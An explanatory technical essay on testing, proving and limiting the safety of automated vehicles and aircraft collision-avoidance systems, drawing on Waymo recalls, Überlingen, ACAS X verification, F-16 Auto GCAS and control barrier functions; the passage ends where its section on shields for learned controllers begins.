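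On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass police on Interstate 280 during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A driver who has never seen one can usually work out what the police want. Software that treats each vehicle as an object to avoid might classify a weaving police car as a slow obstacle to overtake, although nobody has confirmed that this happened.

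The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo's recall over closed lanes still had no final remedy at the end of November.

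The ban is compatible with a good overall safety record. Waymo claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times found that its crash rate per mile was falling. But the cars drive few of their miles in construction zones, so an average over all miles is a poor measure of how they behave there, where workers on foot are at risk. Proving a low rate of rare accidents also takes a very large number of test miles.

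#### An officer hidden by passing traffic

The recall over police directions followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where officers were controlling traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand summary of the filing, crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms the outline and adds that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

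The car had recognised the officer and obeyed, but it seems to have treated the instruction as valid only while the officer was in view. Reactive systems are prone to this mistake because an order to stop can remain in force long after the officer has disappeared from their inputs. A test would miss the fault if the officer stayed in plain sight throughout, so the tester has to block the car's view, for example by driving a lorry between them.

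The school-bus recall concerns a similar mistake, since the cars stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that Waymo added to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that this aim may have overridden the aim of staying stopped for school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

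One fix is to make a car follow an instruction until the officer cancels it or the bus folds away its stop arm. If the officer walks away without waving the car on, the car needs either a time limit, which could expire too early, or a remote worker to release it.

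## Testing and proving aircraft collision-avoidance rules before use

Waymo corrected several of its cars' rules after incidents on public roads. Engineers have fewer chances to learn this way from aircraft collision-avoidance systems, because pilots seldom need them and one failure can kill everyone on two aircraft. They have therefore tried to find faults in the rules before use, through simulation, mathematical proof and statistics. The system airliners now use went into service with a weakness that these methods could have exposed.

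### TCAS and the collision at Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a last defence if air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks the radio replies of nearby aircraft and recalculates the time until their closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. TCAS cannot move the aircraft itself, so the pilots are part of the control loop.

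On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence in Universal Time:

- 21:34:42: TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft.
- 21:34:49: A controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend.
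- 21:34:56: TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the control column forward.
- 21:35:03: The controller repeats his instruction.
- 21:35:10: TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster.
- 21:35:24: TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, while it is descending at about 1,800 feet a minute.
- 21:35:32: The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

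The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS advisory, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised. The BFU found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had flown against their TCAS advisory. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory regulations. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS.

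TCAS had a way out of this situation. The version in both aircraft could reverse its advice, which would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to continue its descent. According to the BFU, a reversal required four conditions:

- The predicted separation is larger in the new direction than in the old one, and over 100 feet.
- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
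- At least 9 seconds have passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds remain.

The Tupolev began 25 to 50 feet above the Boeing, so it had to get more than 100 feet below the Boeing. Adding up the vertical speeds in the Tupolev's TCAS memory suggests that it got only about 70 to 95 feet below, about 16 seconds before the collision. Then the Boeing obeyed the instruction to descend faster, and the gap closed again.

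A reversal of the collision-avoidance instructions at 21:35:12 might have left about 800 feet between the Boeing and the Tupolev. This assumes that the Boeing's pilot would have responded after five seconds with the standard acceleration, a quarter of normal gravity, and that the Tupolev would have kept descending as it did. The estimate is rough because the recorded speeds lag behind the true ones.

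The conditions had the reasonable purpose of preventing frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. But the 100-foot condition seems to have been based on the assumption that a pilot who went the wrong way would soon open a clear gap between the aircraft, which does not happen if both descend together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) notes that the reversal logic rested on assumptions and engineering judgement that later experience called into question.

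*TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists the flaw as a contributory factor in the Überlingen collision and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan. FlightGlobal reports that researchers identified eight other cases in Europe over five years in which "collision was only avoided by chance".

A simulation in which both pilots followed their instructions would not have shown the flaw. The test needed one pilot who followed the instruction and one who flew the wrong way at nearly the same vertical rate. Version 7.1 of TCAS II made it easier to trigger a reversal of the climb or descend instructions when aircraft stay within 100 feet of each other vertically. It also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off".

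### A table of advice computed in advance

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, which the FAA developed, they wrote a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold and a list of penalties for undesirable events. A computer then found the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every situation in the model and stored the results in a large table. ACAS X is still a reactive system, because all the planning takes place before the flight.

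In a simplified version, each situation consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the seconds left until they pass and the advice in force. The model gives the probability of each situation that could follow a second later, since the other aircraft might start to climb or the pilot might be slow to respond. A near-collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one, and there is also a penalty for changing the advice.

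The computer starts at the moment the aircraft pass, when the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time:

cost of an action = its immediate cost + the average cost of the best action in each possible next situation

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. With 30 seconds left, waiting leads to a near-collision in 0.4 per cent of cases, even with the best advice later, and climbing now reduces this to 0.1 per cent. The expected penalty is therefore 0.004 for waiting and 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 for climbing, so the table's entry is to wait. Ten seconds later, the chance of a near-collision might be 6 per cent with waiting and 0.8 per cent with climbing. The expected penalty is then 0.06 for waiting and 0.018 for climbing, so the entry is to climb.

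In flight, the sensors leave some doubt about the situation, so ACAS X weights the entries for the likely situations by their probabilities and chooses the advice with the lowest average cost.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and gave 65 per cent fewer alerts. These results, from simulations of real-world encounters, are promising because reducing false alarms usually reduces safety too. However, an engineer could at least read the 100-foot condition in the TCAS rules, whereas the ACAS X table has no such line. The new advice could also be worse in some encounters, since the 20 per cent improvement is an average.

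### Searching for near-collisions in simulation

A straightforward way to test the table is to simulate many random encounters and count the near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a mature system these are so rare that nearly every random run ends safely and reveals little about which encounters are dangerous.

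Falsification is an automated search for an input sequence that makes a system break a stated requirement. To guide the search, engineers often use a robustness score, which is the smallest safety margin over a whole run. Two aircraft are far enough apart if either distance is large enough, so the margin at each moment is the larger of these two numbers:

- horizontal distance − 500 feet
- vertical distance − 100 feet

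A negative score means that the aircraft came too close at some point.

For example, suppose one aircraft is flying level, 100 feet above another, and will pass directly over it in 25 seconds. A simple rule tells the upper pilot to climb at 25 feet a second (1,500 feet a minute). The pilot responds after d seconds, while the lower aircraft climbs at w feet a second. If the upper aircraft reaches its climbing speed instantly, the height difference as they pass is:

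100 + 25 × (25 − d) − 25 × w

The aircraft approach each other so fast that only this moment matters, and the score is the height difference minus 100.

| Pilot's delay (d) | Other aircraft's climb (w) | Height difference | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0 ft/s | 600 ft | 500 |
| 5 s | 10 ft/s | 350 ft | 250 |
| 10 s | 10 ft/s | 225 ft | 125 |
| 10 s | 15 ft/s | 100 ft | 0 |
| 10 s | 18 ft/s | 25 ft | −75 |

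The falling score shows during the first three runs that longer delays and faster climbs are more dangerous, so the search can keep moving in that direction. A pass-or-fail test would not show this during those runs.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for the most likely failure instead of the one with the lowest score. They point out that a search can almost always reach a failure if it may do anything, so the worst run is not always worth knowing about. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving software could avoid that collision.

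The method controls the simulator's random disturbances, such as sensor noise and the other aircraft's manoeuvres. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.01. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities ranks runs in the same order and lets the program score a run one step at a time. The program tries some disturbances, runs the encounter to its end, and uses more of its remaining runs on the branches that came closest to a likely failure.

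Much of the ACAS X simulator's internal state is hidden, so the search cannot set it directly. Lee and colleagues instead control the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the program can return to a promising point and continue differently from there.

As part of the ACAS X validation team, the researchers tested prototypes in encounters with two and three aircraft and reported their results to the developers while the design could still change. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, searching for encounters in which only the new system failed. This comparison is especially useful to a regulator because an average improvement can hide such cases.

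A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. The ranking by likelihood depends on the probabilities in the model, so if the model makes it very unlikely that a pilot will fly against an advisory, an encounter like Überlingen will rank low. The number of failures found also does not give a failure rate. In a report on stress tests of TCAS, MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains that such tests are meant to produce some failures for engineers to study, while a realistic estimate of risk requires encounters drawn from a model of the airspace.

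### Proving which advice is safe

A proof can cover every encounter that a model allows. A model checker went through the steps of Amazon's software one by one, but it cannot do the same with the positions of moving aircraft. Engineers instead use a hybrid model, which combines switching rules, such as when new advice may replace old, with differential equations for the aircraft's motion between switches.

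Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published such a proof for ACAS X in 2015. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their basic theorem. The aircraft start in a situation where the current advice is safe. The following steps then repeat any number of times:

1. The system either leaves its advice unchanged or issues new advice that passes a test for safety.
2. The pilot accelerates towards the advised vertical speed.
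3. Both aircraft move.

The theorem is that the aircraft never collide. The proof uses the invariant that the advice in force is always safe, and shows that no step can violate it.

Most of the difficulty is in defining "safe". Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets advice to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft upward at a quarter of normal gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the advised climb rate and gains 39 feet in that time. From then on, its total height gain t seconds after the advice is 25t − 164 feet.

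If the other aircraft is flying level h feet higher, the climbing aircraft has to rise h feet to reach its height and another 100 feet to clear it. The advice is safe if this has happened by the time they come within 500 feet horizontally:

25t − 164 ≥ 100 + h

The advice has to come at least 10.6 seconds before that point if the two aircraft are at the same height, and at least 18.6 seconds before it if the other aircraft is 200 feet higher. Both figures rise by 5 seconds if the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond.

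This inequality defines a safe region and covers infinitely many encounters. Jeannin and colleagues derived such regions for the different kinds of advice and compared them with an actual version of the ACAS X table. They found counterexamples, where the table's advice lay outside the safe region. Under the assumptions above, an order to climb with the other aircraft 200 feet higher and 15 seconds left would be a counterexample.

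A counterexample of this kind might not lead to a collision, because the system might still correct its advice in time. The basic theorem covers only advice that is safe without further changes, so the researchers also studied advice that later advice could make safe. This is a fairer test of a system that updates its advice every second.

The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to automatically derive the formula for such a region from the aircraft's path. Automation matters because the table changed repeatedly during development, and the design may change again before a proof that takes months is finished.

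The theorem covers only pilots and aircraft that behave as the model assumes, so it does not apply to the Tupolev at Überlingen, whose pilot flew against the advice. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes one assumption by treating the encounter as a game, in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions and the proof must show that a safe response to them exists. Allowing more behaviour makes a proof apply to more real flights, but it also shrinks the region that can be proved safe. If the other pilot may do anything, almost no safe region remains at short range.

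### Proofs about neural networks that replace the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table needs more variables, and an early version took up over two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. But a network that matches the table closely at the stored points might still give strange advice between them.

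Each node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With 300 such nodes in a network, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "positive" and "zero", far too many to check one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that treats the network as a set of linear constraints and splits a node into its two cases only when necessary. It proved, for example, that most of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs for which a network broke another requirement. Some of the proofs took many hours.

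Most leading tools now calculate upper and lower bounds on every node and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. A very small network shows why splitting helps. Write pos(x) for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the output be:

y = pos(x) − pos(x − 1)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately gives a maximum of 2 for y. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it combines the first term's largest value with the second's smallest, which occur at different values of x. Splitting the range at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, y equals x, and above 1, it equals x − (x − 1) = 1, so the requirement holds across the whole range.

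These tools have improved a lot. One called α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine benchmark in that competition, and the best tools settle most questions about them within minutes. The tools can also handle much larger networks, but there they usually prove only that small changes to one particular input, such as a photograph, do not change the network's answer.

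Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only one decision at a time. A network could give acceptable advice at every point and still alternate between "left" and "right" as the aircraft moves, so that the aircraft never gets out of the way. Ruling that out requires a proof about the closed loop of network, aircraft and pilot, which is considerably harder because small uncertainties accumulate from one second to the next. Many proofs also assume exact numbers, while the onboard computer rounds them, so a network proved to meet a requirement by a small margin may violate it in flight.

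### What no algorithm can decide

A hybrid automaton is a hybrid model with a finite number of modes, such as "climb" and "descend". No algorithm can correctly determine, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can ever enter a given state, such as a collision. Mathematicians therefore call this problem, known as reachability, undecidable.

A hybrid automaton can imitate any computer program. In principle, a program needs only two counters that it can raise by one, lower by one and compare with zero. A hybrid automaton can store a count n as a continuous quantity equal to 1/2ⁿ, so a count of 3 is stored as 1/8. Halving the quantity adds one to the count, doubling it subtracts one, and a value of 1 means the count is zero.

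Suppose the automaton enters the mode "collision" exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether the automaton reaches that mode could also decide whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

The question becomes decidable if the continuous part is simple enough. In a timed automaton, every continuous variable is a clock. All the clocks run at the same speed, and the rules can only reset them or compare them with whole numbers. The clock readings then fall into a finite number of groups, with the same behaviour within each group, so a program can check them all. Some models with variable speeds are also decidable, provided that each speed stays within a fixed range and the model resets a variable whenever its speed range changes, but an accelerating aircraft fits neither kind of model.

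Undecidability means that no single method works for every system, but engineers can still prove properties of a particular system, as the ACAS X theorem shows. A person can supply the safe region, so the computer only has to check it, which is easier. However, Lee and colleagues note that if a theorem prover finds no proof, engineers cannot tell whether the property is false or the program just failed to prove it.

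### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Counting failures avoids the need for a proof, but rare failures require a great many trials. Suppose every trial fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent.

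Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need to drive them 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

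Aviation sets a much stricter limit of about one collision per billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL's *Collision Risk Due to TCAS Safety Issues* (2010) estimated that the reversal flaw and the misleading "adjust vertical speed" instruction together caused a risk of 9.8 collisions per billion flight hours, about ten times that limit. Showing by flying alone that a system meets the limit would take around 3 billion flight hours without a collision, and EUROCONTROL had recordings of 3.4 million hours.

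It could still estimate the collision risk because it counted dangerous events rather than collisions, and it found two of each kind. Near-collisions provide evidence much sooner, but someone has to estimate how many of them would end in a collision. The result was also quite uncertain. An earlier estimate had put the risk at one collision every 3 years, and the new data changed it to one every 7.5 years.

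The 3/n bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. Suppose a car has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only 0.1 per cent of them, or 275,000 miles, in construction zones. The bound for construction zones is then 3 ÷ 275,000, or about one death per 92,000 miles. If the car later drives 10 per cent of its miles in construction zones, the data can no longer rule out an overall rate of one death per 920,000 miles, a hundred times the human rate. The car may well be safe in construction zones, but the earlier miles provide very little evidence either way.

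Changing the software has a similar effect, because the cars drove the earlier miles under a different decision rule. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero. Companies can argue, often correctly, that a small change leaves most behaviour as it was, but that argument rests on engineering judgement rather than statistics. The trials also have to be independent. Cars that all stop in the same blackout provide much less evidence than the same number of cars stopping for unrelated reasons.

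### Advice that TCAS withheld over Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River as the airliner approached Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner's TCAS issued a traffic advisory 19.2 seconds before the collision but issued no instruction to climb.

TCAS blocks all resolution advisories on a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground, so it could not have issued one to the airliner, which was at about 450 feet when the traffic advisory came. The NTSB concluded in a summary of its findings, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, that the system had worked as designed.

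The limit exists to prevent false alarms. When engineers set it, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off would have triggered advisories in aircraft that were about to land. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these alarms with a lower limit. The NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limit since. In the other failures, a rule became dangerous when conditions around it got worse, whereas this restriction stayed in place after the original reason for it had weakened.

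The traffic advisory was a poor substitute for a resolution advisory. The airline had trained its pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and for nine seconds the helicopter's lights were probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind it. Many of the airline's pilots told investigators that they did not know the height below which TCAS stops giving resolution advisories.

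Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have been enough, because ACAS Xa currently has the same limits. At the NTSB's meeting on the accident, Wagner (2026) presented simulations of what ACAS Xa could have done (*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). In the accident's circumstances, ACAS Xa gave its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS. With the limit lowered to 300 feet, it reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90 per cent. A version for helicopters that is still in development reduced the risk by more than half, even with the airliner's TCAS unchanged.

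These results are a strong reason to reconsider the limit, but they do not establish that 300 feet is the right height. That also depends on how often the lower limit would make pilots abandon a safe landing. Estimating how often requires simulating thousands of ordinary approaches to busy airports, with helicopters nearby and aircraft waiting on the ground.

A search for near-collisions could have exposed the danger earlier if it had included low-flying helicopters near the runway and kept the limits switched on. Proving that every advisory is safe would not have revealed the danger, because such a proof doesn't cover moments when the system gives no advisory.

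Airlines may not benefit from ACAS Xa soon. Engineers completed its standards in 2018, but European regulators did not accept the system until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for Europe. When the NTSB published its report in January 2026, no airliner was using ACAS Xa and no regulation required airlines to switch to it.

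## Limiting a system while it runs, as in the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

If a controller is too complicated to prove safe before use, engineers can add a small system that takes over when an accident is close. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which works this way, saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

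In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this rescue to introduce the general method, which they call runtime assurance.

### The main controller, the monitor and the backup

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. A main controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human being, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A much simpler backup controller can do little except bring the system to safety, for example by braking to a halt. A runtime monitor switches control between the two.

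At each step, the monitor calculates where the main controller's next action would leave the system. If the backup could still reach safety from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over. The backup can always reach safety from the present state because this is true at the start, the monitor blocks any action that would make it false, and the backup's own actions keep it true. This proof does not depend on how the main controller chooses its actions, so engineers can replace or retrain that controller without repeating the proof.

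Satisfying the invariant requires more than being safe at the moment. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's path from the current state. The first method leaves less to calculate at run time but becomes very difficult for complicated machines. Simulation works better for such machines and in changing surroundings, though its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they extend.

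### How Auto GCAS decides to take over

The system in the student's F-16, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System or Auto GCAS, uses simulation. The pilot is the main controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA slides from the 2009 flight-test programme, describes the steps:

1. Predict the recovery path from the aircraft's present motion, weight and thrust. The path consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g and a climb.
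2. Scan a stored map of ground heights ahead of the aircraft, keeping only the highest point at each distance.
3. Compare the path with this profile.
4. If the path would come too close to the ground, take control and fly it.
5. Return control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

A rough calculation shows why the system predicts a path instead of acting at a fixed height. Suppose an F-16 is flying at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) and needs two seconds for the delay and the roll. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5 g pull-up, and the remaining 4 g bends the path into an arc with a radius of 250² ÷ (4 × 9.8), or about 1,590 metres.

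| Dive angle | Height lost in delay and roll | Height lost in pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 87 m | 24 m | about 110 m |
| 45° | 354 m | 467 m | about 820 m |

A fixed trigger at 820 metres would interrupt all low flying, while one at 110 metres would be far too late in the steeper dive.

For the same reason, engineers measure in seconds how early the system acts. A recovery that would just scrape the ground has zero seconds to spare. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. By this criterion, an alert pilot would not find a takeover a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In the 45-degree dive, 1.5 seconds adds about 265 metres.

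#### Why preventing collisions comes last

The system has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or act when a part it depends on has failed.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It must allow low flying, combat manoeuvres and close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The order makes sense for a collision-avoidance system because a pilot can turn the system off. The FAA VAIL Project explains that operators switch off an automatic system that constantly interferes, and that unnecessary pull-ups can distract or disorient a pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

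Real emergencies are so rare that false takeovers would outnumber them even at a very low rate. In the US Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro counts four saves by May 2016, less than two years after the system entered service, on a fleet that had grown to more than 600 F-16s. If each aircraft flew an invented but plausible 250 hours a year, one false takeover per 10,000 hours would mean 15 a year, compared with two or three saves.

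The order also means the system does nothing in uncertain cases. Staying off is a safe default while an alert pilot is flying. It would be much harder to justify in an aircraft without a pilot, where nobody else would steer the plane away from the ground.

### The record of saves, and a shared sensor

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the total at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither source dates its total, so the current one may be higher.

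Most of these saves are probably genuine, since the system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. But a list of saves omits any flights on which the system should have acted and did not. The list is also far too short to confirm the laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 deaths, since one fatal collision alongside 12 saves would lower the observed rate to 92 per cent.

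Flight testing is better evidence for the manoeuvre itself. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights "without a single failure". By the 3/n rule, that is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.2 per cent per pull-up. The tests are weaker evidence of how the system performs with faulty data or with almost no time left, because Skoog's test plan required crews to simulate every run beforehand and keep at least 1.5 seconds in reserve.

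Skoog lists "no additional sensors required" among the features of Auto GCAS. This makes it cheap to install, but it also means the system relies on the aircraft's existing navigation equipment. If that equipment gave a bad enough reading of which way is up, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe integrity checks that prevent this by keeping the system off when its inputs look wrong.

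Two F-16 crashes show why the shared equipment matters. On 8 December 2020, a pilot on a night training flight in Michigan lost GPS satellite data shortly after take-off and tried to realign his navigation system in the air. He died in the crash, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. On 11 December 2023, another F-16 crashed near Kunsan in South Korea. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes it to the failure of a combined GPS and inertial unit, which disabled the main flight and navigation instruments in bad weather.

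These faults do not show what Auto GCAS did on either flight. But a navigation fault can cause the system to switch itself off, and at night or in cloud the same fault can disorient the pilot, so the protection may be missing when the pilot needs it most. Boeing's redesigned MCAS also stays off when its sensors disagree, but an airliner can usually do without MCAS. A separate sensor that measured height above the ground directly would reduce the F-16's problem, but it would be another part to buy and maintain.

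### A braking limit, and a wet road

A car approaching a stationary obstacle needs a much simpler monitor. Let v be its speed, δ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration once they do. The car covers vδ during the delay. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The backup can stop in time only if:

gap > vδ + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the gap must exceed 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

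On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared. The delay still costs 7.5 metres, but the braking distance doubles to 37.5, so the gap must exceed 45 metres. A monitor with the dry-road figure would let the car come within 26.25 metres before braking. After the delay, 18.75 metres would remain, and the speed at the obstacle would be:

√(15² − 2 × 3 × 18.75) = 10.6 metres per second

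The car would hit the obstacle at 38 km/h even though the monitor followed its rule exactly. The proof would still be correct, but it assumes a car that brakes at 6.

The formula also holds only if the car keeps a steady speed during the delay. But nobody has proved anything about the main controller, which might be accelerating the car. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would reach 16.5 metres per second in that half second, and the gap needed on a dry road would grow from 26.25 to about 30.6 metres. The monitor can be independent of the main controller only if its designer allows for the worst thing that controller can do.

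### Intervening gradually with a control barrier function

A monitor that switches a vehicle straight from normal driving to full braking jolts passengers and strains machinery. It can also chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the limit. Many engineers therefore use a filter that changes the main controller's command only as much as needed to stay within the limit.

Call the spare distance h, the gap minus the distance needed to stop:

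h = gap − vδ − v²/(2a)

A filter can allow the safety margin h to shrink by at most k × h per second, so the limit falls as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. A control barrier function is a quantity like h for which some available command can always satisfy this rule.

With the car's acceleration written as u, the gap shrinks at v and the stopping distance grows at (δ + v/a)u. The rule then becomes:

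u ≤ (kh − v) ÷ (δ + v/a)

For the car on the dry road, with k = 1 per second, this is u ≤ (h − 15) ÷ 3:

| Gap at 15 m/s | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50.25 m | 24 m | +3 m/s² |
| 41.25 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 33.75 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 26.25 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the main controller keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter does not intervene until the distance falls to 41.25 metres, and then it brakes progressively harder. The calculation assumes that the brakes act immediately and keeps the half-second allowance as extra distance. On the wet road, the same car at 26.25 metres has a spare distance of −18.75 metres, so a smoother filter does not correct for a wrong value of *a*.

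With a single limit, the filter only has to use the lower of the requested acceleration and the allowed one. With several limits, a computer usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for a fast machine. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derive a direct formula instead.

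Finding h is harder. The stopping distance gives h for a car on a straight road, but *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) calls finding a suitable h "generally challenging".

A correct filter can also stop the system from doing its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a filter can create new resting points, some of them stable. For example, a robot's main controller might always steer straight towards a goal behind a long wall. The filter removes the part of each movement that would take the robot into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal, then stops. If somebody nudges it sideways, it slides back to the same place, so it never reaches the goal.

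Engineers often smooth noisy measurements, but smoothing them before they reach the filter can disable it completely. In experiments reported in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), none of the runs with this smoothing step stayed safe. The smoothed reading did not respond immediately to the command, so the safety condition no longer depended on the command and the filter had nothing to adjust. The paper's own method kept every run safe in one version and 92 per cent of runs safe in another, which began its hardest braking later.

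### Shields for learned controllers

A learned controller often chooses from a list of actions, and a shield specifies which of them are allowed in each situation. The system takes the action the controller chose if it is allowed, and otherwise replaces it with one that is.

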